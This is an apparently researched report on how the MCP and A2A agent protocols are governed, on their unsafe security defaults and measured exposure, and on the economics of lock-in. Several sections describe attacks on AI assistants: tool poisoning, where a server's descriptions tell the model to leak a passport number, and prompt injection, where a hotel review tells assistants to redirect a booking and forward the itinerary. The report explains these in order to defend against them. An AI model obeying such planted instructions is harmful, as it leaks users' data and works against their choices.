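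Influence over the foundation is expensive. Platinum membership costs $350,000 for companies already in the Linux Foundation, and all eight places are taken. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI held them at launch. Each Platinum member has a guaranteed board seat and a representative on the Technical Committee, which sets the requirements for new projects. Platinum members also chair the foundation's seven working groups, including those on security and identity, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The board's chair, David Nalley, works for AWS (Salivio, 2026, *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair*). A company with fewer than 100 staff can join for $5,000 if it already belongs to the Linux Foundation. Anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings.

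### One change from proposal to release

The removal of MCP's handshake shows how a change gets through. Hefner and Roth wrote the proposal, *Make MCP Stateless*, so that a server could understand each request without having seen the earlier ones. These are the dates on record:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Hefner and Roth's proposal created |
| 11 March 2026 | Companion proposal to remove sessions created |
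| 21 May 2026 | Release candidate locked |
| 28 July 2026 | Final specification published |

The handshake proposal predates the procedure it went through, the Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), which MCP introduced on 31 July 2025. A SEP is a design document that explains a change, the reasons for it and its effect on existing software. It needs a sponsor, who reviews it, asks for revisions and takes it to the Core Maintainers. The handshake proposal's sponsor was Kurtis Van Gent, a Core Maintainer who works at Google Cloud and co-led the group responsible for MCP's connections.

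The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks and can accept a proposal, reject it or send it back. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, they look for a working prototype, a clear benefit, community support, and a fit with the roadmap and design principles. Security is not on that list by name, but each proposal must have a section on its security implications, even if there are none.

After accepting the changes, the maintainers locked the release candidate, and library authors and other developers had about ten weeks to try it on real workloads. They could report problems, but the maintainers had already chosen the design. The final version came out 405 days after Hefner and Roth's proposal.

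The companion proposal, *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), took only 139 days, helped by the earlier debate. It lists Alexander as both author and sponsor, so the Core Maintainers made the first independent decision on it. The rules have since become stricter. A working group now has to sponsor a proposal, or the Core Maintainers can do so as a body, usually when the idea is theirs. A proposal that finds no sponsor within 180 days becomes dormant.

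A second new rule requires tests for any proposal that changes the protocol's observable behaviour. Each MUST and SHOULD in the proposal needs either a test or a recorded reason for not having one. This should catch libraries that implement the same requirement differently. But the rule exempts security recommendations that don't change observable behaviour. Testing the messages between client and server also can't show whether the traveller's assistant asked before it paid for the hotel.

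In their 2026 roadmap, the maintainers called the full core review of every proposal a bottleneck and planned to let trusted working groups accept proposals in their own fields. Under the current guidelines, the Core Maintainers still decide which proposals to accept.

### Twelve months' notice

The July 2026 version also added a policy for retiring features, written and sponsored by Delimarsky, one of the two Lead Maintainers. Every feature is now Active, Deprecated or Removed. Deprecating a feature requires a proposal that gives the reasons and explains how developers can move to something else. Any replacement must already be in the specification, not in a draft. The deprecated feature must then stay for at least twelve months, and removing it requires a second proposal.

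Three core features are now deprecated, including Roots, which lets a client name the folders a server should work in. They must remain in every version published within a year of 28 July 2026. That includes the release planned for March 2027, so the earliest regular release that could drop them is the one in September 2027, 14 months after the deprecation. An older way of connecting to remote servers, which MCP replaced in March 2025, has a shorter transition of three months from the policy's adoption. The maintainers had not yet removed anything under the policy when the July version came out.

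In the same release that removed sessions and the handshake, the maintainers promised developers twelve months' warning. They made these removals without that much notice, about ten weeks after the release candidate appeared, and described them as a clean break that they did not want to repeat.

Long notice helps a company with hundreds of working servers, but it could also keep an unsafe feature in the specification for a year after everyone agrees it is unsafe. The policy therefore allows shorter notice when a feature is removed for security reasons. Zuplo, which sells software for managing connections between programs, gives the minimum as 90 days. Regular releases are six months apart, so removing a feature that quickly could require a special release.

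### Who holds the votes

MCP has had more than 2,500 contributors, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). MCP's two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work for Anthropic. Soria Parra co-created the protocol there. Delimarsky joined from Microsoft and became the second Lead Maintainer in April 2026.

They belong to the Core Maintainer group, which has six other members. At least three of those work for competitors: Van Gent at Google Cloud, Clare Liguori at AWS and Nick Cooper at OpenAI. Seats belong to people rather than their employers, so a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the seat. One reason given in the original governance proposal was to prevent capture by any one organisation.

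The Lead Maintainers' powers work against that aim. They can veto any decision, appoint Core Maintainers directly and remove them. Only they can propose a change to the governance rules, which then needs the support of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, or six votes if all eight take part. Van Gent, Liguori and Cooper could block a change by voting together, but they could not propose limiting the veto.

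In A2A, the companies themselves hold the seats on the Technical Steering Committee. It began with one representative from each founding company: AWS, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. IBM gained a seat in August 2025, when it merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. Google therefore had one vote in eight on a protocol it had invented, a much weaker position than Anthropic's in MCP. But all eight companies sell cloud services, business software or network equipment, and hotel chains and travellers have no seat.

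### How this differs from a consensus body

The IETF is the closest comparison because anyone can take part there too.

| | MCP | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Anyone can write a proposal, but a working group or the Core Maintainers must sponsor it | Anyone can submit a draft and join a working group |
| Decision | Core Maintainers vote, and Lead Maintainers can veto | Rough consensus, then approval by the steering group |
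| Appeals | To the Core Maintainers, if a working group's leader closes a proposal | To the area director, then the steering group, then the Internet Architecture Board |
| Patents | Contributors license any patents that their own contributions need | Participants disclose relevant patents they know of |
| Security | The author writes a security section | The author writes a security section, and security specialists review the draft |
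| Time | 405 days for the stateless change | Median of 1,170 days for an RFC in 2020 |

Someone who thinks an IETF working group has ignored a serious objection can appeal to people outside that group. An author whose MCP proposal fails can revise it or write a competing one, but the same maintainers will judge the result, and nobody outside the project can overturn their technical decisions.

MCP's patent terms are better than the IETF's in one respect, because contributors grant a licence instead of only disclosing their patents. But the Apache licence binds only contributors, so a company that pays for Platinum membership and contributes nothing to the specification makes no patent promise under it. By contrast, a W3C working-group member's promise covers the whole standard, apart from excluded patents.

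For unsafe defaults, the biggest difference is that MCP's procedure does not require anyone independent of the project to review a proposal before the vote. MCP has a Security Interest Group, which Delimarsky co-leads, and many of its contributors know the subject well. Outsiders can look at the release candidate, and under the new release cycle described in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026), the maintainers can still make critical security fixes in the last month. By then, library authors will have implemented the design, and it will be hard to change.

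### Is a foundation enough?

The Agentic AI Foundation argues for foundation governance on the grounds that A2A's 150 or more partners, which include direct rivals, would not stay together if one of them controlled the protocol. In *MCP Is Growing Up*, Jones (2026) adds that without shared tests, developers copy whatever the largest implementation does, so its maker ends up setting the standard in practice. Tests that anyone can run give smaller projects a better chance of being compatible. Jones is a vice-president of the foundation and so not a neutral source, but the argument is sensible.

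The stateless change is better evidence. A Google engineer sponsored it, and Anthropic did not use its veto even though the change replaced part of Anthropic's original design.

That example also shows whose problems get attention. Sessions were costing big operators money, and those operators employ people in the Core Maintainer group. An unsafe default mostly harms users, who are less likely to know that the group exists. A maintainer can take up their case, but the group has no seat reserved for representing users and no appeal process for them.

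Critics have also objected to the foundation's fees. The day after it launched, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a W3C mailing list that it looked like "a pay for access model" (quoted in Cornejo, 2025). That fairly describes the foundation's board, but Platinum membership does not buy a vote on MCP's text, and W3C charges its members too. Anthropic's control over MCP depends much more on the Lead Maintainers' powers, which would be the same if membership were free.

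The foundation protects well against a company closing its protocol or starting to charge for it. It gives outsiders much less protection against a bad design that the maintainers like. Requiring an independent security review before a design is accepted, with a published reply to each objection, would help and might delay acceptance by only weeks.

### Other groups writing rules for agents

Several older consortia now work on agents too, mostly by publishing advice. The Coalition for Secure AI, part of the standards consortium OASIS, began in July 2024 with members including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It published principles for designing secure agents a year later, and a paper on MCP's security in January 2026, 14 months after MCP's release. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard built on OAuth, published a white paper on agents' identities in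 October 2025, 11 months after the release. Neither group can require changes to MCP or A2A.

The FIDO Alliance, whose specifications underlie passkeys, has a longer record of writing technical rules. It launched publicly in February 2013 and published its first finished specifications 22 months later, in December 2014. That was faster than the IETF's recent median, but MCP went through five versions in less time.

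The newest group, made up of OpenAI, Notion, Microsoft and NVIDIA, has published only a letter, *Interoperable Context* (2026). On 7 December 2026, it committed the four companies to helping customers move information between AI tools. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Team Up to Make AI Data Portable* (2026) reported that they were developing standards for this. In the letter, the companies promise to adopt and extend existing standards, including MCP, and to write new ones together where none exist. They invite others to join a working group, but set no deadline and do not explain how the group will make decisions. Anthropic and Google did not sign the letter.

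The companies define context broadly enough to include a person's habits and preferences, but accept that platforms may keep conversation histories, memories and personalisation private. A traveller who changed assistants might take saved documents and written instructions, while the old platform kept the memories built up from a year of bookings. The companies writing the rules are also the ones that would have to release those memories, which could be the hardest part to replace.

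## Which unsafe defaults did MCP and A2A ship with, and were they repaired?

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, had no rules for checking who was calling a server. It described authentication and authorisation as "not currently part of the core MCP specification" and let clients and servers make their own arrangements. The maintainers added rules in March 2025 and have tightened them three times since, but a remote server that accepts requests from anyone still conforms to the protocol.

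MCP also let local servers run with the user's full privileges, passed unchecked tool descriptions to models, and did little to limit the scope of access tokens. A2A accepted unsigned Agent Cards. The maintainers have improved most of these defaults but have not fully reversed any.

### Servers that accept anyone

The missing rules mattered less when MCP servers ran on the user's own computer, where the operating system keeps outsiders away. A server on the internet has no such protection. Hosting platforms such as Vercel and Hugging Face give it a public address without requiring authentication, as Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design*. Anyone who finds the address can list the server's tools and call them. For example, if a travel company's server has tools for looking up bookings and issuing refunds, a stranger can use them.

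This has exposed real data. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-records server that a company had meant for internal use but that gave any caller access to more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Most of the other open servers sampled in the study were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data.

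People are also looking for such servers. A study published by SANS (2026) found systematic scanning for MCP servers in 14 days of logs from one small web host, although the host ran none.

The March 2025 version of MCP added an authorisation framework but left it optional ("Authorization is **OPTIONAL** for MCP implementations"). Remote servers that supported it SHOULD follow its rules. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from that version on, but that is true only for servers that use MCP's authorisation. Authorisation is still OPTIONAL in the July 2026 text, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

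A server that publishes weather forecasts or train times doesn't need to know who is asking, which is a reason to leave authentication optional. But the maintainers could have made it the default for remote servers and let operators turn it off.

### Four revisions of the authorisation rules

Suppose the traveller's assistant needs a calendar provided by a remote MCP server. Under OAuth, an *authorisation server* opens a page in the traveller's browser and asks for approval. It then sends a short-lived code to the assistant's return address. The assistant exchanges the code for an *access token*, which it attaches to each request.

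| Version | Main additions | Risk they address |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth with PKCE, automatic registration of clients | Unidentified callers, stolen codes |
| June 2025 | Separate authorisation servers, tokens tied to one MCP server | A dishonest server reusing a token elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Client identities published on the web, permissions requested in steps | Impostor clients, overly broad tokens |
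| July 2026 | A check on which authorisation server replied | Codes sent to the wrong authorisation server |

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects the code. The assistant generates a secret and sends only a scrambled version of it with the opening request. It sends the original when it collects the token, so a thief who has only the code cannot collect the token. This matters for programs on people's own computers, which cannot reliably keep a permanent password hidden.

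The March version also recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an assistant register itself with an authorisation server it has never dealt with. Model Context Protocol argued that clients could not know every server in advance and that manual registration would annoy users. In the same text's example, the MCP server issued its own tokens, so a company that only wanted to offer a flight search might have ended up running a login system too.

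In June 2025, the maintainers separated the two jobs. MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins, according to the OAuth specialist Parecki (2025). The server now publishes *protected resource metadata*, a short file that names its authorisation server. The assistant also has to send a *resource indicator*, the address of the MCP server where it will use the token. Each server must reject tokens issued for a different one. Otherwise a dishonest hotel server could try the token it received on the traveller's calendar.

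The June release came with a guidance page, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), which covers the "confused deputy" problem, where an attacker gets a trusted intermediary to misuse its access. An MCP server may connect many assistants to an outside service under one shared identity. If the service remembers that the traveller approved that identity, it may not ask again when an attacker's program uses the same identity. The current guidance therefore requires such a server to get the traveller's approval for each client program separately.

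The November 2025 version recommended Client ID Metadata Documents as a way to register. The assistant's maker publishes a description of the program at a web address it controls, and that address serves as the program's ID. The authorisation server can then see which domain is behind a request and decide whether to trust it. On personal computers, the document proves who owns the domain but not which local program will receive the authorisation code. The same version added support for OpenID Connect Discovery, which many companies' sign-in systems already use to publish their settings.

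In July 2026, MCP added a defence against *mix-up attacks*. An assistant may deal with dozens of authorisation servers, and a dishonest one could trick it into handing over a code issued by an honest one. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the assistant sends the attacker its PKCE secret along with the code. The assistant must now record which authorisation server it expects a reply from and compare that with the name in the reply. Model Context Protocol describes these attacks as more common in MCP because one client connects to so many servers. However, authorisation servers are only advised (SHOULD) to include their name, and the check gives no protection if an honest one leaves it out. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

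They also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, which can leave authorisation servers with duplicate registrations and abandoned credentials, according to *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* (Dash, 2026). This registration method had also created a serious security problem, which Zhou and colleagues measured.

### What researchers found on deployed servers

Four studies give a share of servers without authentication, and their answers range from about 10 to 100 percent.

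*Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) reports an early scan by the security company Knostic, which used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Zhou and colleagues searched Shodan and a similar service, FOFA, then sent an MCP handshake to 28,715 candidates to see which were live. Padilla combined 11 sources, including code repositories and MCP directories, and scanned four times in July 2026. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) ran a pattern scanner on source code from the public MCP registry, without contacting live servers.

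| Study | Sample | Without authentication | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 119 checked by hand, of 1,862 found | 100% | Small sample, and the search probably favours open servers |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% | Misses servers behind firewalls, includes demonstrations |
| Padilla | 464 live remote servers on 21 July 2026 | 23% | Leaves out servers that answered with an authentication error |
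| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 registered servers | 9.57% | Cannot see protection added when someone deploys the code |

Zhou and colleagues' figure is the best estimate for servers on the public internet, because their sample is large and includes servers with authentication. Two researchers reviewed 100 of the servers and found only one that was not a real MCP server. Of all 7,973 servers, 30.45 percent used OAuth and 29 percent used fixed keys or tokens. Kraishan's much lower figure is compatible with this, since a registry also includes programs that people run only on their own computers.

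Padilla's headline figure, 91.8 percent of 414 tested servers, is the share without OAuth, and some of those servers asked for a key. The figure is also too high, because Padilla excluded servers that answered with an authentication error, which is how a server that uses OAuth normally responds to an unknown caller. The paper also counts 687 tools for running system commands on 640 servers. The server count is doubtful because it exactly matches the number of services that Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* had placed in its "system control" category, in a scan of 12,520.

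Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* overstates Goldberg's result. It reports 1,862 servers without authentication, but Knostic verified only 119 of them.

Other scans count open servers but don't measure their share of the total. GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* reports more than 2,000. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes exposed servers that could manage a company's cloud systems or send bulk WhatsApp messages. Censys found about 90 that offered tools with names such as `run_command`. Some exposed servers may be decoys, as Censys suspected of one that appeared to offer a company's production passwords.

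Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that did use OAuth (the match with Goldberg's 119 is a coincidence) and found at least one flaw in every one. On 114 of them, anyone could register a client with any return address, so an attacker who persuaded the traveller to approve a request could receive the code. Another flaw, found on 81 servers, was accepting logins with PKCE missing or weakened, and on 72 the approval page did not show where the code would go.

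These 119 servers are not typical of all OAuth servers, because Zhou and colleagues chose them from those that offered Dynamic Client Registration and left out 316 that strict company controls made untestable. Even so, the results show that two of the March 2025 rules protected a login only if the server was stricter than many developers made it. Servers had to check return addresses, but that does little good when the attacker has registered the address. Clients also had to use PKCE, but an attacker can leave it out if the server doesn't require it.

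### How long operators took to adopt the rules

Zhou and colleagues found OAuth on only 30 percent of the remote MCP servers they scanned. Their paper came out 14 months after the March 2025 version of the MCP specification, but some of the flaws they reported have 2025 catalogue numbers, so part of the data may be older than the paper. The lag in deploying MCP's OAuth rules was therefore at least six months and probably more than a year. Almost 60 percent of servers had some kind of authentication, but operators could have added fixed keys without the specification.

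Other evidence points to slow updates. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covered 8,401 projects, found that 27.9 percent of clients had adopted MCP's new method of connecting to remote servers about six months after it replaced the original. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) still described MCP's June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one.

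In April 2026, Censys found that 89.4 percent of servers reported the March 2025 version of the protocol. This is weak evidence that the servers were out of date, because a server using the old handshake may just return the version the scanner proposed. The 1,034 services that returned the November 2024 version are stronger evidence, since they had probably gone more than a year without an update.

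The four studies can't be combined into a trend from 100 percent down to 10, because each sampled a different population. Padilla repeated the same scan, but only over nine days. Of the 464 servers live on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Many were probably experiments, which makes lag harder to define, because an abandoned demonstration may disappear before anyone updates it. The dangerous servers lasted longer, with only 9 of the 41 that Padilla rated critical gone.

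### Tokens that allow too much

A token has *scopes*, which set what its holder may do, such as read or change a calendar. Under the July 2026 rules, a server SHOULD name the scopes that a request needs. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope on the server's published list.

The maintainers intend that list to cover only basic functions, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If the calendar server makes that mistake and names no scopes, an assistant that only needs to see free days will also ask for permission to edit and delete appointments. If the user approves, anyone who steals the token can edit and delete them too. The maintainers argue that a general-purpose client can't tell which scopes it needs and that the user can still refuse, though a traveller who wants the trip booked may well approve the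 whole list.

The November 2025 version made narrower tokens easier to use. A client can start with permission to read, and the server can ask for more when the client first tries to change something. The July 2026 version clarified that the client should keep its earlier permissions when it adds new ones. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time across several systems and need new permissions along the way. Keeping the old permissions saves the user from approving the same thing twice, but it also makes the token more powerful as the job goes on.

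The March 2025 rules recommended limiting how long tokens last but set no maximum. They did not address servers that use fixed keys, which made up 29 percent of Zhou and colleagues' sample. A fixed key typically works until someone revokes it, and MCP has no standard way to narrow what the key allows.

### Local servers with the user's full rights

When an assistant starts a server on the traveller's computer, the server runs under the traveller's own account. A flight-search server can therefore normally read the same files as the traveller, including tax returns and saved passwords. MCP's authorisation rules don't cover local servers, which SHOULD instead take their credentials from the settings the host gives them at launch. The protocol doesn't restrict what they do afterwards.

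The November 2025 MCP update began requiring explicit consent before a client installs or runs a local server, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026). Under the current guidance, a client that offers one-click installation MUST show the complete command, mark it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. The guidance only recommends (SHOULD) that the client run the server in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that blocks access to other files and the network.

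Consent protects users less than a sandbox does. The command may show only a package name, which tells the user little about what the program will do. A sandbox would limit the damage from a malicious package even if the user approved it. Making sandboxes compulsory would be difficult, because operating systems provide them in different ways and some servers need wide access to be useful. But a host could give a server no access at first and let the user add folders one at a time, as the guidance already recommends.

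Internet scans can't show how many hosts do this, because they only reach remote servers. Padilla thinks local servers may be the majority.

### Agent Cards without signatures

Since its launch, A2A has let publishers leave their Agent Cards unsigned. Version 1.0 has a standard method for signing them but does not require signing.

The risk depends on where the assistant gets the card. If it fetches the card over an encrypted connection from the hotel's domain, the connection already shows where the card came from. The risk is greater when the card arrives through a directory or another agent, which could replace the hotel agent's address with its own. Clients should verify a signature if they find one, so an attacker might avoid the check by removing the signature.

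A2A could fix this by requiring signatures on any card that doesn't come directly from its publisher's domain. The four studies of deployed servers cover only MCP, and Zhou and colleagues do not establish whether A2A deployments have the same flaws.

### Descriptions that the model follows

A malicious MCP server can put instructions in its tool descriptions, for example telling the model to include the traveller's passport number in every hotel search. Security researchers call this *tool poisoning*. Hasan and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found it in 5.5 percent of 1,899 open-source servers. Padilla's scanner flagged 47 of 414, but it relied partly on a list of suspicious phrases, so it may have flagged some harmless ones.

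The March 2025 version introduced *annotations*, labels that a server can use to mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. Clients must distrust these labels unless they trust the server. By March 2026 the community had made five proposals for new annotations, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). More labels might help honest servers describe their tools, but a dishonest server could still mark a file-deleting tool as read-only.

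Kanellopoulos objects in *Tool Metadata Poisoning* that telling clients to distrust tool descriptions doesn't solve the problem, because the model still reads and follows them. The criticism is fair, since the model can't choose a tool unless the client gives it some description.

Descriptions can also change after the user has approved a server. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, notes that the operator of a hosted server can change them at any time, while changing them on a local server usually requires the user to install an update. Kraishan found that 40.6 percent of registered servers with more than one version had silently changed what they advertised, and that 4.2 percent, possibly overlapping with these, had moved their remote endpoint to a different host while keeping the same registry identity. Most of these changes may be innocent, but MCP did not alert people who had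 already installed the server.

MCP could do more to protect users from tool descriptions that change after approval. A server that supports change notices SHOULD send one when its list of tools changes, but a malicious server can simply not send it. The protocol could instead require the client to store a fingerprint of each approved description and ask the user again if the description no longer matches. This would catch later changes, but not a description that was malicious from the start.

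### Why no message format stops prompt injection

Tool poisoning is one form of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will process. The text can also come from a web page, an email or a review. Suppose a guest uses a hotel review to tell AI assistants to recommend a different hotel and forward the traveller's itinerary. The hotel's server works as intended and returns the review exactly as the guest wrote it. Authentication succeeds, the token is valid for that server, and any signature would be genuine.

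The attack works because the model receives the traveller's request and the review as text, and may treat both as instructions. A protocol can label the review as data, but it can't guarantee that the model will treat it that way. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack in 2023, before MCP existed, as Padilla notes.

A protocol can limit the damage. If the assistant's token lets it search for hotels but not send email, the injected instruction to forward the itinerary will fail. A confirmation request gives the traveller a chance to notice something odd. Under the Model Context Protocol, hosts are supposed to obtain the user's consent before any tool call, but the formal requirement is only that a human SHOULD be able to refuse one. Even when hosts ask, a traveller who sees dozens of requests may stop reading them.

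The specification also can't prevent ordinary programming errors. Akamai found serious flaws in three popular database servers for MCP, including one with the maximum severity score of 10. One server put unchecked input into its database queries, a mistake that predates agents. But another cause was missing authentication, which a safer default might have prevented.

### Response times

The specification's response times varied from about three months to 16:

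| Weakness | Clock starts | Change to the specification | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authentication rules | 5 November 2024 | Optional OAuth framework, 26 March 2025 | 141 days |
| Tokens usable at the wrong server | 26 March 2025 | Resource indicators, 18 June 2025 | 84 days |
| Starting local servers without consent | 5 November 2024 | Consent rule, 25 November 2025 | At most 385 days |
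| Risks of automatic client registration | 18 June 2025 | Alternative recommended, 25 November 2025 | 160 days |
| Mix-up attacks | 26 March 2025 | Issuer check, 28 July 2026 | 489 days |
| Malicious tool descriptions | April 2025 | No complete fix | More than 15 months |

The starting dates were set differently for each default. For the lack of authentication, it is the date of the first specification, which disclosed the problem. The IETF had published defences against misdirected tokens and mix-up attacks years before MCP adopted OAuth without them, so the response time for those is counted from that adoption. For local servers it is counted from MCP's launch because no single disclosure stands out, so the true response time may be shorter. For automatic registration, the starting date is June 2025, when the dangers appeared in MCP's own guidance. For tool descriptions, it is the date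 of a paper by Radosevich and Halloran that Padilla cites.

Most of these repairs took much less time than writing a new consensus standard would have, largely because the maintainers could adopt methods the IETF had already finished. But the mix-up defence had been available since 2022, so MCP could have included it from the start. A reviewer who knew OAuth well might have pointed this out in March 2025.

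Some of the response times also end at a change that did not fully fix the problem. The 141-day response produced rules that a server may ignore. Automatic registration stayed in the specification after MCP recommended an alternative, and the maintainers took another 245 days to deprecate it. Carey expects it to be removed after summer 2027, more than two years after the first warning.

### Who should make the defaults safe?

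MCP's maintainers have said since 2024 that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". They expect developers of hosts and servers to obtain consent, control access and protect data. The charter of MCP's authorisation interest group similarly leaves hosts to decide how to identify their own users, and assigns the identity and trustworthiness of servers to other groups in the project.

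This is a reasonable position on sandboxes and approval screens, which are part of the host. No message from a server can prove that the traveller read a warning. The position is also partly right about user identity. An MCP server can tell which user made a request if it issues each user a separate OAuth token through its authorisation server, although Schneider complains that it can't.

It is less convincing on authentication. Padilla argues that the problem lies in developers' tools, because the quickest way to set up a server for the web produces one that accepts anyone. Elasticsearch and Redis, two widely used data stores, had earlier shipped with open network access, and their users then had to secure large numbers of installations. Padilla wants MCP's official libraries to turn OAuth on by default for remote servers, and the specification to require a deliberate choice to turn it off.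 Zhou and colleagues also want stricter wording that makes PKCE enforcement and limits on return addresses absolute requirements.

Neither change would require the protocol to enforce compliance. Authentication would be on by default, even for a developer who never read the specification, and the operator of a public weather server could still turn it off.

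## When does an early default become hard to change?

If MCP's official libraries turned authentication on by default, most new servers would be safer, but the thousands already running would stay as they are. Assistant makers would then have to decide whether to keep connecting to the old servers. Such decisions can lead to *lock-in*, where users keep an inferior option because switching isn't worthwhile for any one of them while the others stay. Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about how often lock-in occurs.

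### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which users arrive one at a time and each chooses a technology once. A user's payoff from a technology is a personal preference plus a benefit that grows with the number of that technology's earlier adopters.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives payoffs for a simple version of the model. Here they apply to two invented agent protocols: Open, which is easy to set up, and Strict, which makes every caller log in.

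| | Payoff from Open | Payoff from Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who prefers Open | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of Open | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of Strict |
| Developer who prefers Strict | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of Open | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of Strict |

Half of developers prefer Open and half prefer Strict, and they arrive in random order. At first, each chooses the protocol they prefer. Suppose that by chance 80 of the first 139 prefer Open and 59 prefer Strict. The next developer who prefers Strict would get 15.9 from Strict (10, plus 0.1 for each of its 59 users) but 16 from Open (8, plus 0.1 for each of its 80 users), and so chooses Open. That widens Open's lead, and from then on every developer chooses Open, whichever protocol they prefer.

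Open wins once its lead is greater than the strength of the preference divided by the benefit per adopter, which here is 2 / 0.1, or 20. Strict would have won with the same lead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix to a paper on computer models, treats Open's lead as a random walk that ends in lock-in at +21 or −21. The chance that Open wins is (lead + 21) / 42, so a lead of only 10 gives it a 74 percent chance. (The appendix prints this formula for the wrong technology.) From an even start, lock-in takes 441 adoptions on average. If the benefit per adopter doubles, it takes only 121, so there is less time to correct a bad choice when a protocol's value depends heavily on how many others use it.

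Neither protocol in this example is better for everyone, but Arthur also showed how an inferior technology can win. Suppose technology A gives each user a benefit of 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, while B gives 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and no one ever adopts B. The first 100 users get a total benefit of 1,495 from A, but they would have gotten 1,885 from B. Paying users enough to choose B until it became the better choice would have cost about 63 at the start, but about 435 after 100 people had chosen A.

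An early default does not always lead to lock-in. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) found that two technologies can share the market if the benefit of extra adopters levels off. That could happen with agents. For example, a travel assistant may need a few hundred airlines and hotels to adopt its protocol but gain little from the next thousand.

### The typewriter keyboard and its critics

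The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). The metal bars of early typewriters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs that did not jam were appearing, some with a more sensible keyboard. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of the rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

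David argues that QWERTY became hard to change because touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, was first taught on it. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that employers had. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because retraining a typist was expensive and changing a keyboard was cheap.

*Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) found that QWERTY was close to the best solution available in 1873 to a serious but temporary problem. Leaving authentication rules out of MCP was arguably a similarly reasonable choice while servers ran only on users' own computers.

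It is much less clear whether QWERTY is a costly mistake today. David cited a US Navy experiment in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that this evidence was dubious. According to Puffert, they cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most.

Liebowitz and Margolis make their broader objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that early choices have lasting effects, and that people may later regret a choice because of something they could not have known at the time. They say the market has failed only if the mistake was *remediable*, meaning that someone knew of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it at a cost lower than the gain. They expect this to be rare because anyone who sees such a gain can profit from it. In the example above,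 an owner of technology B could spend 63 to attract the first users and then charge later ones for part of the extra 390.

They also point out that an early lead can disappear quickly. Sony's Betamax had the American home video recorder market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was ahead, largely because it could record for longer. Laboratory experiments support them too. Hossain and Morgan found no lasting lock-in to an inferior product in experiments published in 2009, as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts.

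The objection is a good reason not to assume that every old protocol is a mistake, but it is weaker for unsafe defaults. Buyers could see how long a VHS tape played, but few travellers can tell whether their assistant's connections are secure. Puffert adds that people often cannot foresee which option will be better, and a market may lock in before they find out. This is especially likely with security, because attackers often take little interest in a protocol until many people use it.

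Companies also have less profit motive to organise a switch when a protocol is open. Anyone may use MCP or A2A for free, so a company that paid developers to adopt a safer rival that was also free could not recover the money by charging later users. If organising the switch would cost more than it gained, Liebowitz and Margolis would not call staying with the existing protocol inefficient. Users would still be exposed to attack, however, and a standards body might be able to lower the cost of switching.

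### When does it pay to refuse an old version?

A simple condition shows why one company may keep an unsafe version that everyone would be better off without. Let V be the value of all a client's connections, and p the share of them whose other end supports nothing newer. Refusing the old version costs the client pV. If L is the expected loss from keeping it, the client gains by refusing only when:

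pV < L

Suppose the maker of a travel assistant earns $1 million a year from its connections, and 5 percent of them are to services that support only an old version without authentication. Refusing those services would cost it $50,000 a year. Keeping them carries a 2 percent chance each year of a breach that would cost it $1 million, which is an expected loss of $20,000 a year. The company therefore keeps supporting the old version, and will do so until those services make up less than 2 percent of its connections.

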